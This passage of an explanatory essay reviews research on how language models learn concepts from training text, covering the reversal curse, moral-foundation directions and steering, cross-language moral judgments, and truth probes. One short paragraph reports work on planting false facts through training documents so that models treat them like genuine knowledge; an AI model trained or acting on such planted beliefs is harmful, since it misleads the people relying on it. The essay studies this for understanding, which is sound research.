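When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, whom they called celebrities, the model also got better at answering questions about the rest. It seems to have learned from the celebrities to attach details to names. The model also reached 86.6 per cent accuracy with a single biography per person when pretraining included questions and answers about half of the people from the start.

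Allen-Zhu and Li therefore recommend that developers use small models to rewrite important but rare texts before pretraining. The machine-rephrased web text in Soofi S's corpus is a large-scale example. Such rewriting puts a fact in more contexts without adding new testimony that it is true or that people care about it.

### Links that work in one direction

PMI is symmetric, so "justice" and "court" get the same score in either order, but next-token prediction depends on the order of the words. A sentence that names a piece of music and then its composer trains the model to predict the composer from the piece, but doesn't directly train it to predict the piece from the composer.

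Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed how much this can matter. They invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" and trained GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, on 30 paraphrases of each. Some facts always had the description first, and others always had the name first. The team then asked about the facts in both directions:

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same direction | Accuracy in the opposite direction |
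|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the training facts put the name before the description, prompting the model with the description made the correct name no more likely than a random name from the training set. The model had not learned even a weak link from description to name. Using other model sizes, training on more facts and adding examples of facts in both orders did not help.

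The 30 paraphrases didn't help either. They changed the wording but always kept the name and description in the same order, so the model saw more examples of going from the description to the name and none of the reverse. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's results, because varied text helps a model learn the connections that text contains. Berglund and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the same failure in models trained from scratch.

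The failure to reverse a fact concerns what models learn from training text, because a model that has "A is B" in its prompt can easily work out that B is A. Berglund and colleagues also found a similar pattern with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. When the team took the resulting 1,573 child-parent pairs and asked for the parent's famous child, it succeeded 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name him when asked for her son. The team couldn't see GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid giving out personal information. But base models from Meta's Llama 1 family, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

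The training objective is part of the cause. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal test where Llama got zero. A training method that made Llama use context from both directions raised its score by about 70 percentage points.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept next-token prediction but changed the training text. They trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, so "Abyssal Melodies" would stay readable in a reversed sentence. These models did far better on reversal tests than models given standard training with the same amount of computing.

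Golovneva and colleagues explain that the problem remains even with trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, the tendency for a few words to be very common and most to be rare. Most facts appear so seldom that a corpus may contain them in only one order. For example, Mary Lee Pfeiffer usually appears in articles about Tom Cruise, so the text seldom mentions her first and him second. Justice is a common concept, and people write about its link to courts in both orders, so this limit should affect it much less than a little-known name.

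## How is a concept such as justice encoded, and whose idea of justice is it?

Frequency and co-occurrence affect how well a model learns a concept, but they don't show what the model computes when it processes a text about justice. To study that, researchers look for a direction in the model's activations, usually by the averaging and subtraction Henry describes. A two-dimensional example is enough to show how the method works.

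### A direction in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations had two numbers instead of several thousand. Two texts about unfair treatment produce (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average (5, 6). Two texts about behaviour that is merely odd, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant, produce (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). Subtracting one average from the other gives

(5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4)

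The length of this difference is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing both numbers by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8).

A text's score along this direction is called its projection. If "The court found the sentence unjust" produces the activation (4, 6), its projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2. If a text about a man singing on a bus produces (3, 2), its projection is 3.4. The average projection is 7.8 for the original texts about unfairness and 2.8 for the other group, so the court example is close to the unfairness average.

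The result depends on the comparison texts as much as on the concept. If we compare the same unfairness texts with texts about disobedience, whose average is (5, 2), the difference is (0, 4) and the direction is (0, 1). Either direction could reasonably be called "fairness". Any other difference between the two groups of texts, such as their length or tone, also affects the direction.

### Five moral foundations in 14 models

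*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Justice falls under fairness, along with rights and cheating. The study covers seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version.

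The researchers started with a published set of one-sentence scenarios and had a small OpenAI model write more, until each foundation had over 200. In one care scenario, a teenager laughs at a stranger struggling with groceries. The comparison scenarios broke social conventions without being immoral. The researchers used the activation at the last token of each text to calculate a direction for each foundation in every layer. Length and tone probably don't explain much of the fairness direction, because fairness scenarios averaged 12.9 words and comparison scenarios 11.9, and both were close to neutral in tone.

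A direction found this way might only reflect the style of the scenarios, so the team tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, keeping only posts with a single, confident label. The team gave the models the text of each post without its label, then compared the projections of, for example, fairness posts with those of posts in the social-convention group.

In the seven base models, all five foundations differed from the comparison group at the best layer. The gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 times the typical spread within a group. Authority had the highest median gap, 0.39, and loyalty the lowest, 0.24. These gaps are modest, although Yu and colleagues call the directions "highly separable". A random authority post has a higher projection than a random comparison post about 61 per cent of the time. For loyalty the figure is 56 per cent, and chance would give 50. The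 team also chose the best layer using the same posts, which makes the gaps look somewhat larger.

Still, the pattern appeared in every base model, which is good evidence that a model can acquire it without post-training. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and midtraining, because developers often release a base model only after both.

Post-training had different effects in different models. It widened the gap for care by 0.35 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the gap for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral, but narrowed the gap for all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model. The gaps changed little in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but its directions became more consistent. In the base version, the labelled posts projected below the comparison posts, the reverse of the expected order, in about a quarter of the cases across layers and foundations. Post-training reduced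 this to 3 per cent, and reduced the rate in the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 33 to 4 per cent.

Fairness was among the least consistent foundations. In at least some layers of three of the four Llama models, posts that people had labelled as about fairness scored lower on the fairness direction than posts about mere convention.

In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care. This was also unexpected, since the theory pairs fairness with care, because both concern the treatment of individuals, and groups authority with loyalty and sanctity. Yu and colleagues suggest that pretraining and post-training both reward compliance, which pulls fairness, loyalty and authority together. Six of the seven base models already showed this pattern, so another explanation may be that people often write about fairness in connection with courts, rules and officials.

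### Splitting a direction into features

A fairness direction can combine many narrower ideas. Sparse autoencoders are a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rebuild each activation, *h*, as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + … + *b*

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *f* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a fixed shift. For each token, nearly every *f* is zero. If the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. An autoencoder that can use only one feature must use the third. Because models store more concepts than their activations have dimensions, autoencoders need far more features than dimensions. The smaller Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the autoencoder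 for its post-trained version has about 131,000 features, with 64 active for each token.

Yu and colleagues used existing autoencoders for four of their models. For each foundation and sampled layer, they took the ten features whose directions were most similar to the foundation's. They searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated each feature most, and had GPT-5.1 describe what those passages had in common. Five people checked the descriptions that assigned a feature to a foundation and corrected about 8 per cent of them.

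In the post-trained Llama, care included one feature for extreme physical suffering and another for emotional distress. One fairness feature responded to laws and court decisions. Another responded to the strength of evidence in scientific studies, as in a passage about screening adults for obesity. GPT-5.1 gave the fairness label for this feature a confidence of 0.86, although grading evidence has little to do with justice as most people understand it. In one Qwen model, a fairness feature responded to business ethics. The fairness direction therefore seems to mix legal procedure, commercial conduct and careful assessment.

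### Steering as a test of cause

A projection can distinguish fairness posts from other posts even if the model makes no use of the difference. Steering tests whether the direction affects behaviour. Researchers add a multiple of the direction *v* to an activation while the model is running:

new *h* = *h* + *αv*

In the two-dimensional example, adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activation for the man on the bus changes it from (3, 2) to (4.2, 3.6) and raises its projection from 3.4 to 5.4. The remaining layers then process the altered activation. If the model's answers change in a predictable way, the direction has a causal effect on them.

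Yu and colleagues gave the models a questionnaire on moral attitudes, with ratings from 1 to 5, and calculated the average rating implied by each model's probabilities. They pushed the models' activations towards or away from each foundation, by up to 20 per cent of an activation's typical length. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating for that foundation rose in nearly a straight line as they increased the push towards it.

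The changes were often small. The smaller Llama had a slope of 1.42 after post-training, so the strongest steering raised its rating by about 0.28 points (0.2 × 1.42). The base version had a slope of 0.41, for a rise of 0.08 points. Post-training also made Mistral much easier to steer, but made the Qwen models about two to four times harder. In 17 of the 20 cases the team compared, steering with a combination of ten autoencoder features had a larger effect than steering with the foundation direction.

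The figure of 68 out of 70 was easier to reach than it sounds, because the team searched every layer and chose the one with the strongest positive, nearly linear response. They also measured the effect of each push only on the matching part of the questionnaire, so these slopes don't show whether steering towards fairness also changed care and loyalty.

In another test, the team steered the models away from authority and towards care, then gave them a different questionnaire on personal values. The answers moved in the direction psychologists would predict in 76 per cent of 84 cases, but the models' descriptions of their own politics moved as predicted in only 4 of 14.

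Steering can also damage a model, so the team tested 11 of the models on general knowledge. Within the main range, scores fell by at most 2.25 percentage points. One of the Qwen models scored 26 per cent before any steering, about what guessing would give on four-option questions, so its result is little use for detecting damage. The team did not fully test for other side effects, such as changes in bias or in what a model refuses to do. The ratings come from questionnaires, which may not predict how a model would advise someone in a real dispute.

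### Is any of these numbers the weight of justice?

These methods produce several numbers that could be called the weight of justice. One is the length of the original difference before scaling, which measures how far apart two groups of texts are on average. In the two-dimensional example, this length was 5 when the comparison texts were about odd behaviour and 4 when they were about disobedience, although the model had not changed. Activations also differ greatly in length between models and layers, so Yu and colleagues scale every direction to length 1, which gives care, fairness and loyalty the same length.

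The size of a projection measures how closely a text resembles the texts used to find the direction. The court line scored 7.2 because it resembled the examples of unfairness. A complaint about cheating at a board game could score higher than a report of a wrongful execution if its wording were closer to those examples. Likewise, a single autoencoder feature may be more active on a passage that quotes a legal definition than on one that describes a serious injustice in plain words.

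The number of features related to justice is an unreliable measure of the concept's weight, partly because researchers choose how many features an autoencoder has. The one for the smaller Llama has about 131,000, while the one for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model has 32,768. A larger autoencoder might split a feature for unfair trials into one for criminal trials and one for civil trials, which would raise the count without any change in the model. The count also depends on the search for example texts. Yu and colleagues found no features that they could confidently assign to loyalty, which they attribute to the limited number of documents they searched.

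The effect of steering is the most relevant candidate because it measures a change in behaviour. But it measures how easily researchers can change a model's answers, not how much the model favours fairness without steering. Suppose one model already gives statements about fairness an average rating of 4.8 out of 5, and another gives them 3. Steering can raise the first rating by at most 0.2 points but the second by up to 2. The model that endorses fairness more strongly would then show the smaller effect.

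The candidate measures also rank concepts differently. Authority had the largest typical gap in the base models and was one of the two foundations with the most clearly identified features. Yet in the post-trained version of the smaller Llama, steering along the direction for authority had less than a fifth of the effect of steering along the direction for care. This comparison mixes different versions of models, but it's hard to say which ranking is correct. Steering with autoencoder features instead had a noticeably larger effect on authority.

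None of these numbers measures preference, because the model never has to choose between justice and something else, such as loyalty or cost. This is true even if such directions are real, which some critics dispute, dismissing them as statistical artifacts.

### Judgments that change with the language

The directions in this study came from English scenarios, and the Reddit posts were also in English, but a model may give different answers about fairness in another language. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Some questions were translations from English or Chinese. For others, people had written the dilemmas and chosen the better action separately in each language.

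In one translated question about justice, someone had stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer was taking a break after overwork, and the model had to judge whether this was a reasonable explanation. It accepted the explanation in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic, it rejected the explanation on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train people effectively. In Hindi, it gave no usable answer.

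The dilemmas written separately in each language provide the fairest comparison, because the models' answers can be checked against the majority choice of speakers of that language. The scores below measure agreement with those speakers, from 0 to 1.

| Language | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
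| Hindi | 0.32 |

Each language had its own untranslated dilemmas, so translation can't explain these differences, but some sets may have been harder than others. The models may also score low in Hindi because they favour different actions from those Hindi speakers favour, understand Hindi less well, or fail to answer in the required format. The results therefore show that the models are less reliable guides to Hindi speakers' judgments, but not how much of the gap comes from a difference in values.

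The models also matched Chinese judgments about as well in English as in Chinese. When the team translated questions from China into the other languages, the models agreed with the original Chinese answers most often in Russian, with a score of 0.51, followed closely by English, Chinese and Spanish.

Farid and colleagues also studied how the best-performing model, Qwen3.5-27B, explained its choices. Another model classified the explanations by ethical theory, and an expert checked a sample of 40. In five languages, the explanations most often used utilitarianism, which judges an action by its effects on overall welfare. In Hindi, they most often used deontology, which judges an action by duties and rules. The explanations therefore differed less between languages than the verdicts did. The models also showed little sign of adopting the values of each language's speakers. The team compared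 the models' choices with the moral values of the people who had judged the same dilemmas. Stronger concern for fairness among these people was linked to the models' choices in opposite ways in English and Spanish, and had no clear link in the other four languages.

### What tracing to the training data can show

Farid and colleagues looked for the source of these judgments using Ai2's Olmo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They traced 26,382 of the model's responses in English and about 7,000 in the other languages with OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the training data for word-for-word matches with phrases in the responses.

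For the English responses, 96.4 per cent of the matching documents came from pretraining. This doesn't show that the model got its moral views there. If pretraining makes up as large a share of Olmo 2's tokens as it does of Olmo 3's (about 97 per cent), random matches would produce nearly the same figure.

About 89 per cent of the web pages that matched Chinese responses were in Chinese, and about 85 per cent of those that matched Spanish responses were in Spanish. These figures are weak evidence of where the model learned to judge the dilemma, because a Chinese phrase can hardly match a page without Chinese text. Olmo 2 was trained mainly on English, and English writing may have influenced its Chinese answers without sharing any phrases with them.

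Only about 3 per cent of the tokens in the English responses belonged to matched phrases. Farid and colleagues take this as evidence that the model generalises from many texts instead of copying moral judgments. That is plausible, but the search settings also limited how dense the matches could be, which may have lowered the figure. Some of the matches were phrases repeated from the question or standard instructions about answer format. The final decision was a single digit, so it contained only about 1 per cent of the matched text.

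Correct and incorrect answers had almost the same amount of matched text, so copying doesn't seem to explain the model's successes. The team acknowledges that a match doesn't show that a document caused a judgment. To test whether it did, researchers would have to remove documents and retrain the model, as Kandpal and colleagues did with trivia questions. The tracing can show that certain phrases were in the training data and which collections contained them, but not whose view of justice led to a particular answer.

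### Counting text and counting people

Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), an Associated Press story from October, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as wanting ChatGPT to reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". An average of humanity's views would have to count people, but a view's share of a corpus depends on how much text expresses it.

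Suppose 90 people put loyalty to family before fairness to strangers and write one page each, while 10 people put fairness first and write 81 pages each. The 10 then supply 810 of the 900 pages, or 90 per cent of the text. If a passage doesn't otherwise indicate its author's view, a model trained to match this text should give the minority's view a probability of about 0.9.

Removing duplicates, filtering for quality and upsampling change these proportions again, but none of them gives each person equal weight. Dolma 3 keeps only English web pages, for example, so people who write only in Hindi don't contribute directly to that part of the dataset. People who publish nothing appear only when others write about them. Even a collection of every text ever written would overrepresent people with the time, education and inclination to write.

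Altman's remark about the average comes from a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), he said the base model learns from all of humanity, "good, bad", and OpenAI then aligns it with written rules called the model spec. He did not claim that pretraining produces the average. The company consulted hundreds of moral philosophers and others about the rules, and Altman accepted personal responsibility for the result. He said the preferences that count are those, "for now, of our user base and eventually of humanity". Users are people rather than pages of text, but they are still a selected group.

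Confino (2024), in *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'*, reported an earlier proposal by Altman to use AI to poll billions of people about their value systems. Such a poll would come closer to counting people, because it could give everyone who answered the same weight, but someone would still have to decide what to do when the answers conflict. If 60 per cent of people consider a practice unjust and 40 per cent consider it a duty, the two views have no weighted average. When Carlson asked about countries where most people oppose gay marriage, Altman replied that users should be free to hold different moral views, which is a policy of tolerating disagreement rather than averaging it.

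Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, raises the more basic objection in Fortune that technology companies risk treating religion as a "rule book" from which they can extract moral principles. That view suits religions based on scripture, above all Judaism, Christianity and Islam. It can distort traditions whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics, and it leaves out the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways people live their faith.

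Keane raised this objection about companies that consult religious leaders, but it also applies to training text. A legal code or a sermon puts an idea of justice into words that a model can learn to predict. In a community where people settle disputes through ritual and long personal relationships, much of what makes a settlement fair may never be written down. A corpus would then contain that community's idea of justice mostly as outsiders have described it.

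## Does a model encode truth, or only what is often said?

A training corpus can overrepresent a false claim as easily as one group's view of justice, because the weight of each depends on how many pages repeat it rather than how many people believe it. For example, a myth about a battle may fill a thousand pages and its correction only ten. We need to distinguish three meanings of "truth" before asking whether a model trained on those pages has learned it.

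"Truth" can refer to a concept, a property of statements, or a disposition to say true things. People name the concept in sentences such as "The witness swore to tell the truth", and a model can learn it like any other concept, from its links to oaths, lies and evidence. "Paris is in France" has the property and "Paris is in Japan" lacks it, though neither sentence mentions truth. The disposition shows in what a model writes. These three don't always occur together. For example, a model that writes a speech for a flat-earther may produce only falsehoods, even if its activations distinguish them from true statements.

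Most of the research concerns truth as a property of statements. The statements that researchers can safely label as true are mostly ones that people also repeat often, so it is hard to tell whether a model encodes truth or frequency.

### The search for a truth direction

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as the same question answered "Yes" and "No". The probe assigns the two statements numbers between 0 and 1, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and training tries to lower

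(1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂)² + (the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂)²

The first part of the loss is zero when the two scores add up to one, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The other part discourages the probe from scoring every statement 0.5, since scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. The probes were often more than 80 per cent accurate, but only 62 per cent accurate on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same basic design as GPT and Llama.

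Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) pointed out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that many properties besides truth fit this formula. When they repeated the method on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 50 to 57 per cent, hardly better than chance. In the last layer, the probe gave sentences without "not" an average score of 0.97 and their negations 0.04. It had learned to detect the word "not", and doing so satisfies the formula very well. A probe could also learn the property "true and commonly believed". The probability that a statement has this property and the probability that it lacks it also add up to one, so consistency alone can't single out truth.

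Training probes on statements labelled true or false doesn't solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann trained other probes this way, and these classified 83 per cent of a set of scientific facts correctly but only 41 per cent of negated ones. Researchers can also label only statements whose truth they are sure of, so they can't use a disputed one, such as "We are morally responsible for our choices", to train or test a probe.

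*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested whether truth probes merely detect probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Across negated sentences about cities, truth and probability were negatively correlated (−0.63). In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Probes trained to tell likely endings from unlikely ones did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some sets where the likely ending was false.

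Steering separated truth from likelihood less clearly. When Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the activations of Llama 2 13B, its true-or-false output for false statements moved 85 per cent of the way to its output for true ones. But a direction they had found from likely and unlikely text moved it 70 per cent of the way. They suggest this may be because true statements were also the probable ones in that test.

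Probable wording can express a claim that few people believe. "France" is a probable word after "Paris is not in", but hardly anyone believes that Paris is not in France. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that because they used simple, uncontroversial statements, they cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe.

### Where truth probes break down

What researchers find can depend on which layer they probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". Yet from layer 4 to layer 10, they classified nearly all the negated statements backwards. The direction found in an early layer may only reflect the association between Paris and France, which adding "not" doesn't change. In the middle layers,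 a probe trained on the plain statements also classified the negated ones well.

Even for the later directions, probes generalised poorly from simple facts to statements that took several steps to check, such as one about how many of five cities are in Germany. Asking the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalling facts.

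Other studies have found more ways a probe can fail. According to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), true and false statements become harder to separate after superficial changes in presentation, such as stray punctuation. Answer length and passages that contain the answer can also mislead probes, according to *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026). *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe fitted only on texts where the model follows its instructions can't distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions call for.

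In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compare what a model says with how a probe scores it. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and wrote false statements that each character would have believed, such as that light waves travel through an invisible aether. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

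After training on 300 answers in character, the model identified itself as the character in 98 per cent of tests, but the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. When the researchers attributed such a claim to the model and then challenged it, the model stood by the claim 14 per cent of the time. More thorough character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model stood by the claims 62 per cent of the time. A model can therefore learn to say false things with little change in the probe's scores, although some kinds of training change both what it says and the scores.

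The same scores suggest that the probe doesn't measure truth alone. After the lighter training, the old beliefs scored 0.43. If that training raised them by only 0.05, they scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above the average false statement. Perhaps the probe scores claims as partly true when many old texts assert them, though any subtle falsehood might also get a middling score. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probe may track how coherent or how likely a statement is.

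Training text can make a model represent a falsehood more like a true statement. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested models trained on documents that asserted false facts. According to Sturgeon and colleagues' summary, the models could treat these claims much like genuine knowledge, except when the claims contradicted basic facts about the world. When a model was warned that its training had included false facts, a probe's score for a claim fell less if the claim came from the training documents than if it had appeared only in the prompt.

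### Why keeping track of truth can improve predictions

Levinstein and Herrmann left open whether models can track truth, and argued that doing so might help a model predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose a specific reason. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the earth is flat. If a model's activations encode that a page is unreliable, the model can better predict the next false claim.

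To check whether falsehoods cluster, the team used 2,913 news articles with events labelled by annotators. Of about 71,000 events with a definite label, 2.09 per cent were certainly false. The probability that two events from the same article were both false was 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 (0.0209²) expected if false events were scattered at random. So if one event in an article is false, the probability that another is false rises from 2.1 to about 4.3 per cent. This is only indirect evidence about false claims, because the labels record whether an event happened, and an article can truthfully report that a court did not overturn a sentence.

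The team then built a toy dataset of short texts, each containing two facts, such as the capital of France followed by the nationality of Churchill. Both answers are correct in a share *ρ* of the texts and random in the rest. If a model has memorised the correct answers but ignores the first fact, the best it can do for the second is to give the correct answer a probability of about *ρ* and spread the remaining 1 − *ρ* over the others.

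If it checks the first fact, it can tell which kind of text it is processing. In a true text, the probability of the correct answer rises from *ρ* to 1, which saves −log₂ *ρ* bits of loss. In a false text, the total probability of the random answers rises from 1 − *ρ* to 1, which saves −log₂(1 − *ρ*) bits. When there are very many possible answers, the average saving is

*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

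This quantity is the binary entropy of *ρ*. One bit equals 0.693 in the natural logarithms usually used for the loss.

| Share of true texts | Saving in a true text | Saving in a false text | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.014 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.08 bits |

Keeping track of truth therefore helps most when half the texts are false. When nearly all of them are true, it helps a lot on the rare false text but little on average. Consistent with this, a truth direction took longer to appear in the models the team trained when a higher share of the texts were true. It still appeared with 99.9 per cent true texts, but not with 100 per cent.

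In the main experiment, a small one-layer model learned 512 facts from texts that were 99 per cent true. It memorised the correct answers within the first 1,000 batches and then predicted them with near certainty, even in false texts. A truth direction appeared quite suddenly, but only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model started giving the memorised answers a lower probability in false texts.

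The layer combines the answer it has memorised for the first subject with the answer in the text, using opposite signs. If the answers match, they cancel out. If they differ, both leave a trace in the activations. The model then rescales the activations to a standard length, which we can take to be 1. Suppose the signal for the second memorised answer has a strength of 1, and the trace is 0 in a true text and 2 in a false one. Rescaling leaves the true text's activations at (1, 0) but shrinks the false text's from (1, 2) to (0.45, 0.89). The signal for the second memorised answer is then less than half as strong as in the true text, so the model is less confident in that answer.

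Nothing in this process depends on facts outside the texts. In the toy world, the "true" answer is the one that most often follows a subject. If most texts named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model would memorise Sydney, and its truth direction would mark as false a text that correctly named Canberra. The model learns to detect whether a text agrees with the usual answers and to predict that the rest of the text will do the same.

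Full-size models show some of the same behaviour. Llama 3 8B gave the correct ending of a factual statement a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering the model along the truth direction raised that probability again. Pythia-6.9B completed 55 per cent of facts correctly after 10,000 training steps and 88 per cent at the end of training. Over the same period, a probe for whether the preceding statements were true improved from a score of 0.67 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

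But the phases overlapped in Pythia, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that rescaling creates the model's truth direction. They present their mechanism as one of several possible ones.

### When right and wrong answers are equally common

In the toy world, the correct answer is always the more frequent one, so the experiment can't show whether truth has any advantage apart from frequency. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) removed the difference in frequency. Its main corpora contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct worked solution and one wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

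Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + *P*(error 1) + *P*(error 2) + …]

The sum covers every error that the program generating the problems could have produced. A model that only matches frequencies would score 50 per cent, because half the solutions in the corpus are correct.

| Parameters | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against one false rule |
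|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a 9-point advantage over random errors, though it was no more frequent. The smaller models' low figures aren't evidence that they favoured errors, because small models spread some probability over wrong answers that never occurred in training. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters put about a third of its probability on such answers despite training only on correct solutions. On another corpus, the advantage over random errors was present at 12 million parameters and reached 9.4 points at 86 million.

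The correct solution had no advantage at any model size over solutions that followed the main false rules. The shares are slightly below 50 per cent mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to give shorter texts more probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent.

A similar test on Wikipedia gave the same result. Krestnikov trained models on a mixture of real paragraphs and paragraphs with consistent substitutions, in which France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. The models favoured the real version of a new paragraph in only 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons.

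The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the later steps correct. The correct solution got 55.6 per cent against this rule at 86 million parameters. Consistency may therefore not be enough for every false rule to compete equally, though Krestnikov doesn't know why this one behaved differently.

### How comparing two answers exaggerates the effect

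Researchers usually test whether a model prefers correct answers by comparing the probability it gives the correct answer with the probability it gives one wrong answer. Suppose half the solutions to a problem are correct, and the other half are spread evenly over ten different errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and each error 5 per cent. The correct solution is ten times as likely as any single error, so it wins every comparison, even though the model is as likely to give a wrong solution as the correct one.

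The same thing happens if a model has learned how often errors occur but can't predict which error comes next. In Krestnikov's model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution won 87.4 per cent of its comparisons with the error in the corpus, but its share against all possible errors was only 59.0 per cent. Krestnikov also trained a small model on two false rules instead of one, choosing between them at random for each problem. The correct solution then won 79 per cent of its comparisons, up from 47 per cent, but its share stayed at 48 per cent. An earlier version of the paper cited this increase as evidence that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress, but Krestnikov has withdrawn that argument.

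How errors divide the probability matters when a model has to give one answer. With four different random errors for every correct solution, correct solutions made up 20 per cent of the total, but an 86-million-parameter model assigned them 36 per cent of the probability. The correct solution could easily be the most likely single answer, although most of the text was wrong.

A shared error has the opposite effect. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed one false rule, the models favoured the false solution in 72 per cent of comparisons, and this rose to 90 per cent when 80 per cent of the solutions followed the rule. These comparisons are fair because each problem had only one possible false answer.

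### Errors that a model can predict

In a further test, Krestnikov changed how predictable the errors were but kept the same set of possible errors for scoring. In the learnable version, each wrong answer was off by one of ten amounts, determined by the last digit of a number in the problem. For example, if that digit was 7, the answer might always be 3 too high. In the random version, the program drew each error at random from the whole set of about 17 or 18 possible errors per problem, so nothing in the problem indicated which one would appear. The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters.

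The correct answer's share was 54.5 to 56.8 per cent against random errors, but 43.1 to 44.7 per cent when the model could learn which error to expect. When the choice of error depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 47.6 to 49.2 per cent. Making the errors predictable was therefore enough to remove the correct answer's advantage.

But it didn't make the expected error more likely than the correct answer. A model with 474 million parameters gave roughly 43 per cent of the probability to the correct answer, 24 per cent to the expected error and 33 per cent to the other possible errors. The correct answer's lower share might mean that the model had moved towards the false rule, or only that it had become less sure of the correct answer. Krestnikov could not separate these explanations. The random and learnable versions also used different problems,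 which makes the comparison less exact.

### Credible sources and repeated claims

People can also resist a popular falsehood by asking who is making the claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models do something similar. They gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, building or event, such as different dates of birth, and attributed each table to an invented source. They measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer.

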